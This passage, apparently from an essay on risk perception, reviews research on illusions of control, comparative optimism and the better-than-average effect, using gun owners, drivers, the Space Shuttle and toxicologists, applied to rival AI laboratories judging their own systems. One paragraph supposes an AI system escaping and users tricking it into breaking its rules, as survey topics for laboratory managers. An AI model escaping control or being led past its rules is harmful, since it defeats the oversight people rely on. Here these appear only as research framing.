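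The link between control and optimism also appears where confidence seems misplaced. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* (Morgan, Reidy and Probst, 2019) compared 38 adults aged 18 to 25 with 40 adults aged 65 to 87. The younger group felt more control over household accidents and thought them less likely, yet had experienced more of them. They also rated their own risk as lower than other people's, while the older group rated theirs as higher. This does not necessarily mean the young were overconfident. The two groups may have been judging different dangers, since an accident at 20 often causes only a bruise, while a fall at 80 can be fatal.

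Working close to a hazard doesn't reliably make it seem less risky. Morgan and colleagues describe two studies in which workers judged pictures of dangerous situations in their own industry. In forestry, the workmen and supervisors closest to the work underestimated the risk, while senior managers and safety officers overestimated it. Among miners, by contrast, those closest to the danger perceived more risk. Both research teams attributed their results to experience and familiarity, which evidently can either raise or lower perceived risk.

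### What control might do to judgment

One way control could reduce perceived risk is through the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing what happens. Researchers at Utrecht University have investigated this idea, which fits Thompson's control heuristic. A driver gets this feeling constantly, because the car responds to every turn of the wheel. The response shows that the steering works, but not what would happen if a lorry crossed the centre line. If the sense of agency does reduce perceived risk, a machine that responds smoothly in ordinary use should seem safer than an equally dangerous one that responds sluggishly.

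Another possibility is that people think more easily of their own precautions than of anyone else's. When they drive, they know they'll brake if the car in front stops, but as passengers they can only hope the driver is watching. If people forget that others take precautions too, that would explain why perceived control changes their estimate of their own risk more than their estimate of other people's.

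A hazard can also look worse when more of its causes come to mind. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some versions left out half of the main categories, and the students had to assign the missing faults to "all other problems". In one version, that category's share should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did nearly as badly. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that starting failures were less common.

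An operator who has spent years listing the ways a plant can fail has the most complete diagram of its faults, and so might judge it more dangerous than a rival's plant, whose faults are out of sight. An operator who mostly thinks about safeguards would tend to judge their own plant safer. This may partly explain why the foresters and the miners differed. It also suggests that engineers who look for faults could be more worried about their own system than the executives who approve its safeguards are.

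Experience adds to drivers' confidence. Slovic and colleagues note that bad drivers who speed and tailgate still make trip after trip without a crash, which seems to prove their skill, while they hear about other drivers in the news only when there is a crash. The same holds for a laboratory that watches its own system run without incident every day and hears about a competitor's only when something goes wrong.

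None of these mechanisms depends on whether the person chose to face the danger. Starr's comparison was about choice (also called volition), which is different from control over the outcome. Airline passengers choose to fly but have no control over the flight. In 2007, Loran Nordgren and colleagues separated the two and found that control over the outcome lowered perceived risk, while choosing to be exposed raised it. They explained the increase by suggesting that people expect to regret a harm they brought on themselves.

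People may accept voluntary risks despite seeing the danger, presumably for the benefits, rather than because the risks look smaller. The managers of an AI laboratory chose to build their system and have some control over it through its safeguards. Having made that choice might make them more anxious about the system than an onlooker, while running the safeguards might make them less anxious. Psychology alone therefore can't predict whether they will judge their own system more leniently than a rival's.

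### When the lower estimate is right

Control often makes people safer. A driver can stop when tired, leave more room in the rain or refuse to drive after a drink, while a passenger depends on someone else to do these things. Someone who feels safer at the wheel may be right, and an operator may also be right to prefer a plant with familiar alarms and a well-trained crew.

Most members of a group can even be right at the same time. Suppose three colleagues share a car and take equal turns driving, with these true crash risks per 100,000 trips.

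| Colleague | When driving | When one of the others drives |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3.5 |
| Carl | 6 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Ann and Ben are safer when they drive, and Carl is safer as a passenger. But the three colleagues' average risk is the same for driving as for being driven, whatever their individual risks, because they do all the driving themselves. If their estimates average 2 for driving and 4 for being driven, the group is biased, though the estimates alone don't show who is wrong. This check isn't possible in a survey where people compare themselves with drivers in general, because the people who usually drive them may really be worse drivers than they are.

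An experiment could also give people evidence about how much control they have. On a test track, for example, some cars could have a second brake pedal for the passenger. Researchers would tell everyone that cars without the pedal crash on 5 runs in 1,000, then ask passengers who have one to estimate their own risk.

- If the track's records show 5 crashes per 1,000 runs with the pedal too, the pedal makes no difference, and passengers who feel safer with it are overestimating their control.
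- If the records show 2 crashes, an estimate of 2 is correct and an estimate of 1 is too optimistic. An estimate of 4 would be an underestimate of control, of the kind Gino and colleagues described.

The records need to come from passengers who use the pedal as they normally would, because having a pedal might lead them to urge the driver on, as the experiment on imagined driving suggests. That would remove some of the pedal's benefit, and the crash rate would reflect the loss.

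Organisations can't run such trials on a reactor or an AI system, but they do sometimes take over technology that somebody else built, as when one company buys another or a ministry takes charge of a plant. Researchers could ask the new managers to estimate the risk of an accident in the coming month, once just before the handover and once just after it, while the design, staff and available information are unchanged. A month is too short for most of the managers' plans to take effect, so if their estimate falls, they trust the technology more because it has become theirs.

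## Owners and builders judging their own machines: guns, cars and the Space Shuttle

Gun owners, drivers and rocket engineers judge the risks of their own machines, and researchers can sometimes check those judgments against records of deaths and accidents. Guns come closest to the case of laboratories A and B, because researchers can ask owners about their own guns and about other people's.

*Guns and Perceptions of Safety Among US Women* (Crifasi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,411 women. Among those who owned a gun, 69.7% agreed that "personally owning a gun will make me safer", but only 35.3% said they would feel safer if more people could legally carry guns. Among women with no gun at home, the figures were 26.0% and 14.8%. A 2021 survey asked men and women the same questions, and 72% of gun owners agreed with the first and 42% with the second (Ward,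 Uzzi and colleagues, 2023, *Differences in Perceptions of Gun-Related Safety by Race and Gun Ownership*).

The two questions differ in more than whose gun it is, because one is about owning a gun, which may never leave the house, and the other is about carrying guns in public. Aubel, Wintemute and Kravitz-Wirtz (2023), in *Optimism Bias in Firearm-Related Risk Perceptions*, avoided this problem by asking 2,558 Californians about the same act, done by themselves and by others.

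| Survey | Owners who say their own gun makes things safer | Owners who say other people's guns do |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, US adults | 72% (owning) | 42% (more people carrying) |
| Crifasi and colleagues, US women | 69.7% (owning) | 35.3% (more people carrying) |
| Aubel and colleagues, Californians, guns at home | 60.6% | 47.1% (everyone in the neighborhood) |
| Aubel and colleagues, Californians, guns in public | 36.5% | 37.2% (all legal owners carrying) |

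Californian owners favored their own guns by 13.5 percentage points at home but not in public. The gap grows to 23 points if we compare their answers about their own guns at home with those about others carrying, as the national surveys in effect do. Much of the national gap may therefore reflect a preference for guns at home over guns in the street. Ward and colleagues suggest that California's strict gun laws may also explain some of the difference between the surveys.

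Aubel and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as optimism bias. But a gun, if it protects anyone, mostly protects the people in its owner's home, so someone can consistently say that her own gun makes her home safer and that her neighbors' guns do little to protect her. The question about neighbors also covers many guns instead of one, and fifty equally safe guns cause more accidents than one.

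The gap also appears among people in gun-free homes, of whom 37.7% thought a gun would make their own home more dangerous and 54.6% thought guns in every home would make the neighborhood more dangerous. Since they had no gun at home, their answers fit general optimism about oneself better than special trust in one's own equipment.

### Whose guns people trust

Many gun owners don't distrust other people's guns. *Firearms and Community Feelings of Safety* (Hemenway, Solnick and Azrael, 1995) reported a telephone survey that asked Americans how they would feel if more people in their community acquired guns. Among non-owners, 85% would feel less safe and 8% safer. Owners split almost evenly, with 41% feeling less safe and 40% safer. Owners who kept a gun for protection were the most likely to welcome other people's guns, with 54% feeling safer and 33% less safe.

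Hemenway and colleagues suggest that gun owners may divide people into the law-abiding and criminals, and assume that the criminals are already armed. They had no data to test this. If they are right, owners also trust other people they consider to be on their side, much as Americans trust Britain with nuclear warheads.

Gun owners' trust in guns can weaken when they imagine a heated argument. *A Psychological Approach to the Gun Divide in America* (Shepperd, Lipsey and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey that asked 11,390 students and staff at the University of Florida how they would feel if people with permits could carry concealed guns on campus. Those who owned a gun for protection said they would feel safer carrying one, and safer if others did too. The researchers suspect that they pictured themselves armed in both cases. But when asked about having a heated argument on campus, the share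 of protection owners who would feel unsafe rose from 14.6% under the existing rules to 35.8% if others could carry guns. Among the other respondents, it rose from under 20% to over 80%.

Respondents also forecast how many gun crimes the campus would see if the law changed. People who owned no gun, or owned one only for purposes such as sport, expected the number to double, while people who owned one for protection expected it to fall. Neither forecast has much support so far. *Effects of implementing permissive campus carry laws on rates of major violence* compared public universities before and after such laws and found no clear rise or fall in major violent crime. However, the laws changed little, since they mostly applied to people over 21 and let universities keep guns out of some places, and the data couldn't isolate gun violence. All groups in Florida also started from a poor estimate,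 guessing that the campus had seen four or five gun crimes in the past year when it had seen one.

### Fear of character and fear of clumsiness

Someone may fear a neighbor's gun because he might use it in anger or because he might have an accident with it. Pallin, Wintemute and Kravitz-Wirtz (2021), in *What does it depend on?*, used the same Californian survey to find out which. About one in six respondents had answered "it depends" when asked whether guns make a home or neighborhood safer, and the researchers asked them to explain in their own words.

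| What safety depends on | Gun in own home | Guns in neighbors' homes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament or mental health of the owner | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| Knowledge and skill | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Storage and access | 28.4% | 9.7% |
| A child or other vulnerable person at home | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Respondents mentioned skill about as often for themselves as for their neighbors, but they mentioned character at different rates. Among gun owners, 24.9% raised temperament or mental health when writing about neighbors and 1.0% when writing about themselves, though each percentage comes from fewer than a hundred owners. Temperament mostly relates to hostile use, but the researchers' category also included general irresponsibility and drug use, which can lead to accidents.

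Storage and children are concerns about accidents, and people raised them more often about their own home. They didn't necessarily think their own guns were more likely to cause accidents, because people worrying about a neighborhood full of guns probably imagine a neighbor shooting at them and have little reason to think about the neighbor's children. But much of the distrust of other people's guns seems to be distrust of their owners' character, which the own-rival gap doesn't measure because it is a difference in accident danger.

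People do rate themselves as safer with guns than others when researchers ask directly about competence. Stark and Sachau (2016), in *Lake Wobegon's Guns*, surveyed 4,950 Americans about their ability to handle a gun in an emergency without freezing or hitting an innocent person. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated themselves 3.99 on average and the average citizen 2.87. Asked how responsibly they could own a handgun, 23% placed themselves in the top 1% of the population. If the sample is representative, at most one in 23 of them can be right. Among respondents who had never fired a gun, owned one or had any training, 20.1% put themselves in the top 1%.

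These answers are an extreme case of the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above the average person. Some of the other answers are weaker evidence of it. Stark and Sachau found that 82.6% thought themselves less likely than average to use a gun in anger, and nearly all of them could be right. Suppose that 95% of people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever doing so and the other 5% have a 1 in 100 chance. The average is then about 6 in 10,000, and 95% of people are below it.

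Stark and Sachau didn't test anyone's skill, but they cite an earlier study by Ehrlinger and colleagues, who gave competitors at a skeet-shooting event a test on guns and asked them to estimate their scores. The competitors consistently guessed too high, so experience hadn't taught them the limits of their knowledge.

It is unclear whether owning a gun creates this confidence or confident people buy guns. Alsan, Schwartzstein and Stantcheva (2025), in *The Universal Pursuit of Safety*, asked people how worried they would be that their children or other relatives might misuse their gun. Among owners, 27% were very or extremely worried, compared with 53% of non-owners who were interested in buying a gun and 71% of those who weren't. At least part of the difference therefore seems to exist before the purchase. Some of the rest may come from owning a gun, but it may also arise because parents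 who worry about their children decide against buying one.

Alsan and colleagues also showed a random selection of respondents a video about the legal and medical risks of owning a gun. The video made both owners and non-owners more worried, but the effect had generally faded two weeks later.

### Guns at home and deaths at home

Most owners in these surveys believe that their guns make them safer. Anglemyer, Horvath and Rutherford (2014) pooled the research and found that people with access to a gun had about three times the odds of dying by suicide and about twice the odds of being a homicide victim. Most of the studies compared people who had died with similar people who hadn't. Critics object that such comparisons can confuse cause and effect, because some people may buy a gun after a former partner threatens them or because they already intend to kill themselves.

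Studdert and colleagues addressed the objection in *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (2020) by following millions of Californians and using state records of handgun purchases. Men who owned handguns killed themselves at more than three times the rate of other men, and women who owned them at about seven times the rate of other women. The risk of firearm suicide was highest right after the first purchase, as one would expect if some people buy guns to kill themselves, but about half of the owners' firearm suicides happened more than a year later. Owners were no more likely than others to kill themselves by other methods. This is some evidence that owners weren't simply more suicidal, although a suicidal person who owns a gun will usually choose it over other methods.

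The evidence on homicide is weaker. Morral, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality*, tracked gun ownership and gun deaths in 16 demographic groups. Higher ownership preceded rises in firearm suicide but not in firearm homicide. Higher homicide rates preceded falls in ownership, the opposite of what we would expect if killings led people to arm themselves. According to UC Davis Health's *Gun owner perceptions about actual firearm dangers*, gun homicides in the home are much more often criminal than defensive. But death counts leave out cases in which a gun frightens a burglar away, and Hemenway and colleagues wrote in 1995 that researchers couldn't agree on how often people use guns in self-defense.

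Owners who think their guns protect them are therefore probably wrong on average about suicide, and may or may not be wrong about intruders. Pallin and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 6% of owners agreed that a gun in the home raises the risk of suicide.

An owner's suicide falls outside the categories of accident and hostile use, because the owner intends the harm and is also its victim. A teenager's suicide with a parent's gun counts as an accident here, since the gun's owner didn't want it. An owner could therefore correctly judge the danger of accidents to adults and the danger from intruders, but still misjudge the total because she doesn't associate suicide with guns and leaves it out.

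### Drivers and automated cars

A driver who trusts herself more than an automated car is thinking about accidents rather than malice, unless she fears that somebody will hack the car. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants, on how safe an automated car would have to be before people were willing to use it.

They found that people want automated cars to be far safer than the average human driver, and attributed this to two tendencies that were not easy to correct. People who consider themselves better than average drivers compare the car with their own supposed skill. People also hold machines to a higher standard than humans, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

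Overconfidence can lead a driver to refuse a safer car. Suppose that human drivers average 10 crashes per million trips and an automated car averages 6. A driver who believes she averages 4 will refuse the automated car. That is sensible if she is right, but if she actually averages 10, she will have 4 more crashes per million trips than she would in the automated car.

Some of the demand for self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver is reasonable, even from people who judge their own driving accurately. Drunk, exhausted and very inexperienced drivers cause more than their share of crashes, which raises the average crash rate. A sober, experienced driver is probably safer than that average and would be at more risk in a car that only matched it. Algorithm aversion is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a crash injures people just as badly whether a human or a computer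 was steering.

### The Space Shuttle

People who build a machine know it better than most owners know their guns or cars. The Space Shuttle is the best-known case in which builders' risk estimates can be compared with a later record. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, and wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle on a flight anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher risks and managers the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

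By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011 it had flown 135 missions and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. We can work out how likely such a record is under each estimate:

- At 1 in 100 per flight, at least two losses in 135 flights would happen about 39% of the time.
- At 1 in 100,000, they would happen about once in a million such programs.

The managers' figure was therefore wrong by a very large factor. The record doesn't show that the engineers were exactly right, because two losses are consistent with any constant risk between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19 per flight, and the risk presumably changed when NASA redesigned the boosters after *Challenger*. Hindsight may also have helped the engineers, since Feynman interviewed them after the accident.

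Feynman's evidence about what engineers and managers believed was informal. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* he describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 and the third's to about 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that it couldn't be quantified and, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000. The sample was only four people, but the disagreement is striking because they worked on the same engine.

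The appendix also lists estimates of the risk of main-engine failure by employer. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the work, put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's engineers were more confident than the customer's, although both groups knew the engine in detail. The flight record does not show which of these two groups was closer. NASA lost no Shuttle to a main-engine failure, but if the true risk of such a loss had been 1 in 300 per flight, there would still have been a 64% chance of completing 135 flights without one.

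Engineers were evidently not always pessimistic, which complicates the idea that people who look for faults all day will worry more than the executives above them. Whose product they are judging may matter just as much, although Rocketdyne's engineers could also have had better data.

Feynman also described how a successful record can mislead. Before a failed booster seal destroyed *Challenger*, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights, and each time the Shuttle returned safely. Managers treated those returns as evidence that the seals had a margin of safety, though the designers had never meant the seals to erode. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

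Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they didn't communicate with their engineers. Only the second involves misjudging the machine. An illusion of control could have contributed to that error, but a manager who never hears about eroded seals can be too confident without any bias.

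The Shuttle estimates cover only accidents, not the possibility that a machine would attack its owners. Feynman also didn't ask the managers how safe they considered Soviet rockets, so we know that they were overconfident about their own vehicle but not whether they would have overestimated the safety of a rival's as much.

### Toxicologists in industry

Experts can also lean toward their employer's interests even when they aren't asked about a particular product. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed members of the US-based Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less harmful than those in universities and government did. Slovic has called this pattern affiliation bias.

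The toxicologists were also divided over whether animal experiments can predict what a chemical will do to people. According to Slovic, those in industry had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests in general, but many of them changed their minds when asked about tests showing that a chemical causes cancer. One reason to doubt such tests is that researchers often give animals very large doses, which may cause cancers that ordinary exposure would not. But toxicologists in universities could have raised the same objection, so it doesn't explain why the change of mind was so common in industry.

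As with the Shuttle, the danger here is accidental, because companies don't sell solvents or pesticides to poison their customers. The survey questions were about chemicals in general, so we can't tell from the answers whether a company's toxicologists trust its products more than a competitor's. We also can't tell how working in industry affects a person's judgment, because toxicologists who already believe that most chemicals are harmless will find jobs at chemical companies more attractive, and the companies may be more inclined to hire them.

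## Optimism about one's own risk, and how much of it is a statistical effect

Even Californians without a gun judged guns in other people's homes more harshly than a gun in their own. This fits a more general tendency to be unrealistically optimistic about one's own chances of harm, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein made famous in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how much their own chances of 42 events, such as divorce or owning a home, differed from their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely.

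Any one of those students may have been right, since some people do have a low risk of divorce. But in an unbiased group, the ratings above and below average should cancel out. Weinstein's students' ratings did not, and other researchers have found the same pattern many times. An entry in FORRT's database, *Why it won't happen to me*, describes a 2020 replication of a later study by Weinstein. The replication found a somewhat weaker effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Researchers agree that people give such answers, but not on whether the answers show a bias.

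### Safer than others, or safer than one is

Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of catching a certain illness. A woman who puts her own risk at 5% and other people's at 15% shows comparative optimism, because she is right about herself but thinks she is safer than others. A man who puts everyone's risk at 2%, including his own, shows absolute optimism, because he underestimates his risk but doesn't think he is safer than others. Weinstein's question detects only comparative optimism.

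Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reviewed research comparing people's risk estimates with their actual risks, and concluded that comparative optimism comes more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own.

The two kinds of optimism can move in opposite directions. For *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* (2021), McColl, Debin and colleagues surveyed 12,378 volunteers in France, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom at three points between February and April 2020. As the first wave of the pandemic grew, absolute optimism fell and comparative optimism rose. The researchers suggest that people became more accurate about their own risk while overestimating the risk to others.

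Comparative optimism may still matter, because the volunteers who showed it took fewer precautions. If they had felt safer because they were more careful, they would have taken more. But the survey can't show whether optimism led people to take fewer precautions or something else caused both.

People can also underestimate their absolute risk. Field measurements in Columbus, Ohio, showed raised levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in 73% of homes, but homeowners in the area put the chance that their own home had a problem at only 27%. Their average estimate was far too low, though perhaps only because they didn't know how common radon was.

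### Unbiased people who look optimistic

A 2011 article by Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn, also called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, explains how unbiased answers can look optimistic.

Suppose that 5 people in 100 will fall ill and that all 100 know their fate. They can answer only that their risk is above average (+1) or below average (−1). The average risk is 5%. The 95 who will stay healthy have no risk at all, so they correctly mark −1, and the other 5 correctly mark +1. The mean answer is

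(5 × 1 + 95 × (−1)) / 100 = −0.9

A researcher who expected the answers to cancel out would see very strong optimism. But the scale doesn't measure how far each person's risk is from the average. The 5 people who will fall ill are 95 percentage points above the average, and the other 95 are 5 points below it. Answers in percentage points would cancel out, because 5 × 95 − 95 × 5 = 0.

Researchers usually offer more than two answers, often from −3 to +3, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Harris and colleagues use the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. If those who will get it mark +3 and everyone else marks −1, the mean is −0.76. For the mean to be zero, the 6% would have to mark nearly +16.

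Real people don't know their fate, but they may know that they smoke or that a disease runs in the family. The artefact still appears as long as people have some such knowledge and use it sensibly, and it is stronger when they know more. This could also explain the link between perceived control and comparative optimism without assuming any bias. Smoking is under people's control, and non-smokers are right to say they are less likely than average to get lung cancer, because the average includes smokers.

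Harris and colleagues cite a study by Wilma Otten and Joop van der Pligt that found more optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100. Some optimism remained on the wider scale, so the scale probably did not explain all of it.

Small samples can add to the problem. If 5% of people will fall ill, a random group of 20 should contain one of them on average. But it will contain none about 36% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time, so a small study is more likely to have too few people at high risk than too many. This matters less than the scale, because the errors would cancel out over many studies.

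Another statistical effect can make people rate their own risk below average, even with a perfect scale and a huge sample. Suppose an illness strikes 5% of people, but everyone believes it strikes 10%. Each person takes a rough test that gives a warning to 80% of those who will fall ill and 20% of those who won't. People who correctly combine the 10% with their test result will put their own risk at about 31% after a warning and about 3% without one. Since only 23% get a warning, their estimates for themselves average about 9%, which is below the 10% they give for the average person. Their reasoning is correct, but because they started from the wrong figure, they are too pessimistic about themselves as well as about others.

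### Knowing more about oneself than about others

Don Moore, who worked with Gino on the mouse-click experiments, and Deborah Small, one of the researchers who tested whether choice creates an illusion of control, proposed a related explanation called differential information. People know less about others than about themselves, so their estimates for others tend to drift further toward the middle of the scale, much as the rival's did in the earlier example of safeguards. A simple model of this is

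estimate = w × true risk + (1 − w) × 50%

where w is the weight a person gives to the facts. Suppose that w is 0.8 for oneself and 0.5 for others, and that the true risk is the same for everyone.

| True risk | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for others | How the person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 27.5% | optimistic |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | neutral |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | pessimistic |

When a risk is 5%, people think they are about half as likely as others to be harmed, but they also overestimate their own risk almost threefold, which a wish to feel safe would hardly explain on its own. When the risk is 90%, they think they are more likely than others to be harmed.

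Students' answers do flip in this way. Harris and colleagues asked 84 students about seven common misfortunes, and the students rated themselves more likely than average to suffer them, by 0.46 points on a scale from −5 to +5. People's ratings of their own abilities reverse similarly. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) repeated a 1999 experiment, this time with 756 Americans, who rated themselves above average at easy things and below average at difficult ones.

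Differential information doesn't explain everything. Price, Pentecost and Voth (2002), in *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias*, found that with one type of question, optimism increased as events became more common, the opposite of what the model predicts. The Columbus homeowners' estimates don't fit the model either. If ignorance had only pulled their estimates toward the middle, they would have put a 73% risk between 50% and 73%, but they put it at 27%.

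Researchers could use the model to test why rival laboratories trust themselves. An AI system's escape is presumably rare, so differential information could make each laboratory think the other's system more likely to escape. Researchers could also ask about something very likely, such as whether users will trick a new system into breaking its rules within a month of its release. Managers affected only by differential information should think their own system more likely than the rival's to fail in this way, whereas managers who simply favor themselves should think it less likely.

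### Tests for wishful thinking

If wishful thinking causes the optimism, people should overrate their chances of all good events, including rare ones. The statistical effects instead predict that most people will rate themselves less likely than average to experience a rare good event, such as winning an award for their work, because most people never will. Weinstein's good events were mostly common ones, such as owning a home, for which both explanations predict apparent optimism.

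In the first of five studies, Harris and colleagues gave 102 women at Cardiff University a list of 40 events, including rare good ones such as a starting salary above £40,000. The students rated how likely each event was to happen to them compared with the average student, on a scale from −5 to +5. They rated bad events as less likely for themselves (−0.32), but they also rated good events as less likely (−0.46), which looks like pessimism. How common the students thought an event was accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and how much they wanted it explained no further variation.

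The other four studies gave everyone the same information about a risk, so nobody had special knowledge of their own case. In one, 96 students saw a grid of squares representing hospital beds, with the beds infected by a deadly virus shown in black. Half estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and half estimated the chance for another student, Sarah. Those estimating their own chance gave slightly higher figures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

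Harris and colleagues also ran a game for real money with 200 people on a London campus. A bag held six counters, one of them red, and a player would draw four times, putting the counter back each time. In some versions, the player began with £5 and lost it if red came up at least once. The chance of drawing red at least once was 52%. People estimated it at 46% on average when red cost money and 37% when it cost nothing. Their estimates were no different whether they or somebody else would be playing. In a repeat of the experiment with more safeguards against misunderstanding, people who stood to lose their own £5 thought a loss was more likely than people judging someone else's game did.

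These experiments are good evidence that wanting to avoid a harm doesn't automatically make people think it less likely. But the players could do little to influence a draw from a bag, and they had all the relevant information in front of them. In ordinary life people must look for information, and Harris and colleagues accept that this search may be biased. The managers of laboratory A, for example, decide which tests to run on their own system. They could judge every result fairly and still become too confident if they avoided the tests most likely to alarm them.

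The experiments also don't rule out egocentrism, the tendency to think about one's own circumstances and neglect other people's. An egocentric student knows that she will probably never have a drinking problem, but forgets that the same is true of her classmates. This would be a real error, but not wishful thinking. Some evidence for egocentrism comes from a study of two-person contests mentioned by Harris and colleagues. Participants could predict the winner better by paying more attention to themselves than to their opponent, but they typically overdid it.

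Weinstein, James Shepperd and two other researchers answered Harris and Hahn's criticism in 2013. They pointed out that it applies only to comparisons made by groups, so it doesn't affect studies that check people's estimates against real outcomes, such as the one on radon. They also thought the artefacts mattered less in practice than Harris and Hahn had suggested, even for group comparisons. Harris and colleagues accept the first point but note that most of the research consists of group comparisons. Against the second, they cite their finding that frequency, but not desirability, predicted the students' ratings.

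The defenders are right that some people underestimate their own risk, but the surveys don't establish this. A group can rate itself as less likely than average to suffer a rare misfortune even if nobody in it is biased. Repeating the survey won't show whether there is a bias, because a statistical effect replicates as reliably as a real bias.

### Can most drivers be better than average?

The better-than-average effect, which Stark and Sachau found in people's opinions of their own gun handling, concerns what people are like now, rather than what will happen to them. In the classic example, *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 161 people, about half in Sweden and half in the United States, to rank either their safety or their skill as drivers among the other participants. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky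 and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state.

| Study | Ranked themselves in the safer half | Ranked themselves in the more skillful half |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, Sweden | 77% | 69% |
| Svenson, United States | 88% | 93% |
| Koppel and colleagues, United States | 93% | 91% |

The last row covers participants who answered on a scale like Svenson's, which had no option for exactly average. Among those who could choose "50% (average)", a smaller share, 78%, claimed to be more skillful than average.

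*Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013) argues that drivers who think they are safer than average need not be overconfident, because accidents are distributed so unevenly that most drivers can have fewer than the average number. But Svenson, and Koppel and colleagues, asked people to rank themselves, and no more than half of all drivers can be in the safer half, however unevenly accidents are distributed.

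In their 2011 article *Apparent Overconfidence*, the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued that most people can have good reason to rank themselves as probably in the better half, even though some of them must be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100 drivers are careful and have a 10% chance of a crash in ten years, while the other 50 are reckless and have a 50% chance. At first nobody knows which kind of driver they are. After ten years, 45 careful drivers and 25 reckless ones have had no crash. Each of these 70 people can work out that their chance of being careful is 45/70, or 64%, so 70% of drivers can reasonably think they are probably in the safer half.

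This defense has limits. Suppose drivers who rank themselves in the top 30% mean that they have at least a 50% chance of belonging there. If their beliefs are reasonable, at least half of them do belong there, so no more than 60% of all drivers can rank themselves that high. By the same reasoning, no more than 40% can place themselves in the top 20%.

In Koppel and colleagues' study, 70.7% of participants placed themselves in the top 30% for safety and 46.5% in the top 20%, which is more than could do so if all of them judged rationally. The shares for skill, 60.7% and 34.5%, are just about possible. Participants may have meant only that the rank they chose seemed likelier than any other, which would loosen these limits, and people who answer online surveys may be safer drivers than the rest of their state. Still, drivers' opinions of their own safety look too favorable for Benoît and Dubra's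 argument to explain completely. In later experiments designed to rule out that explanation, Benoît, Dubra and Moore found that people still placed themselves too high on easy quizzes.

### Trying to correct optimism

Weinstein thought that students were optimistic partly because they forgot that others might have as much in their favor. In a second study in 1980, he had students list the factors affecting their own chances of eight events and gave the lists to another group. Reading the lists made the second group less optimistic, but not fully realistic. Weinstein and Elizabeth Lachendro later reduced optimism by having people take the perspective of a typical student. Harris and colleagues suggest that this may have corrected the comparison people were asked to make more than any bias in their thinking. A few people at high risk raise the average risk of a rare misfortune, so the typical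 student really is at less risk than average.

In four studies in 1995, Weinstein and William Klein tried to reduce people's optimism about their own health risks. They told people about the relevant risk factors, had them compare themselves with someone at low risk, or had them list things about themselves that raised their risk. None of this reduced optimism. But people became more optimistic when they imagined someone at high risk or listed the things that protected them, so it seems easier to increase optimism than to reduce it. If part of the optimism in such studies comes from the rating scale, teaching people about risk factors won't remove that part.

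It also matters whether a correction changes people's estimates of their own risk or of other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reviewed studies that asked about the two separately. Negative moods and anxiety, previous experience of a misfortune, attention to one's own risky habits and perceived control mainly changed people's estimates of their own risk. Changing the person they compared themselves with mainly changed their estimates of the other person's risk.

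In two experiments, students in a happy mood appeared more optimistic than students in a neutral mood, but only because they rated the average student's risk higher. They rated their own risk about the same. Sad moods raised students' estimates of their own risk, though the result was not quite significant in one of the experiments, which was very small.

Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd note that people may not change their own behavior much when they revise their estimates of other people's risk. But drivers who came to believe they were more likely than average to cause an accident said they were more willing to wear seat belts and drive slowly. If laboratory B let A's managers inspect its safeguards, the managers might lower their 10% estimate for B. The gap between their two estimates would shrink, but they would have no new reason to improve their own safeguards unless they also saw evidence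 that their 2% estimate for A was too low.

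## Explaining one's own accidents and other people's

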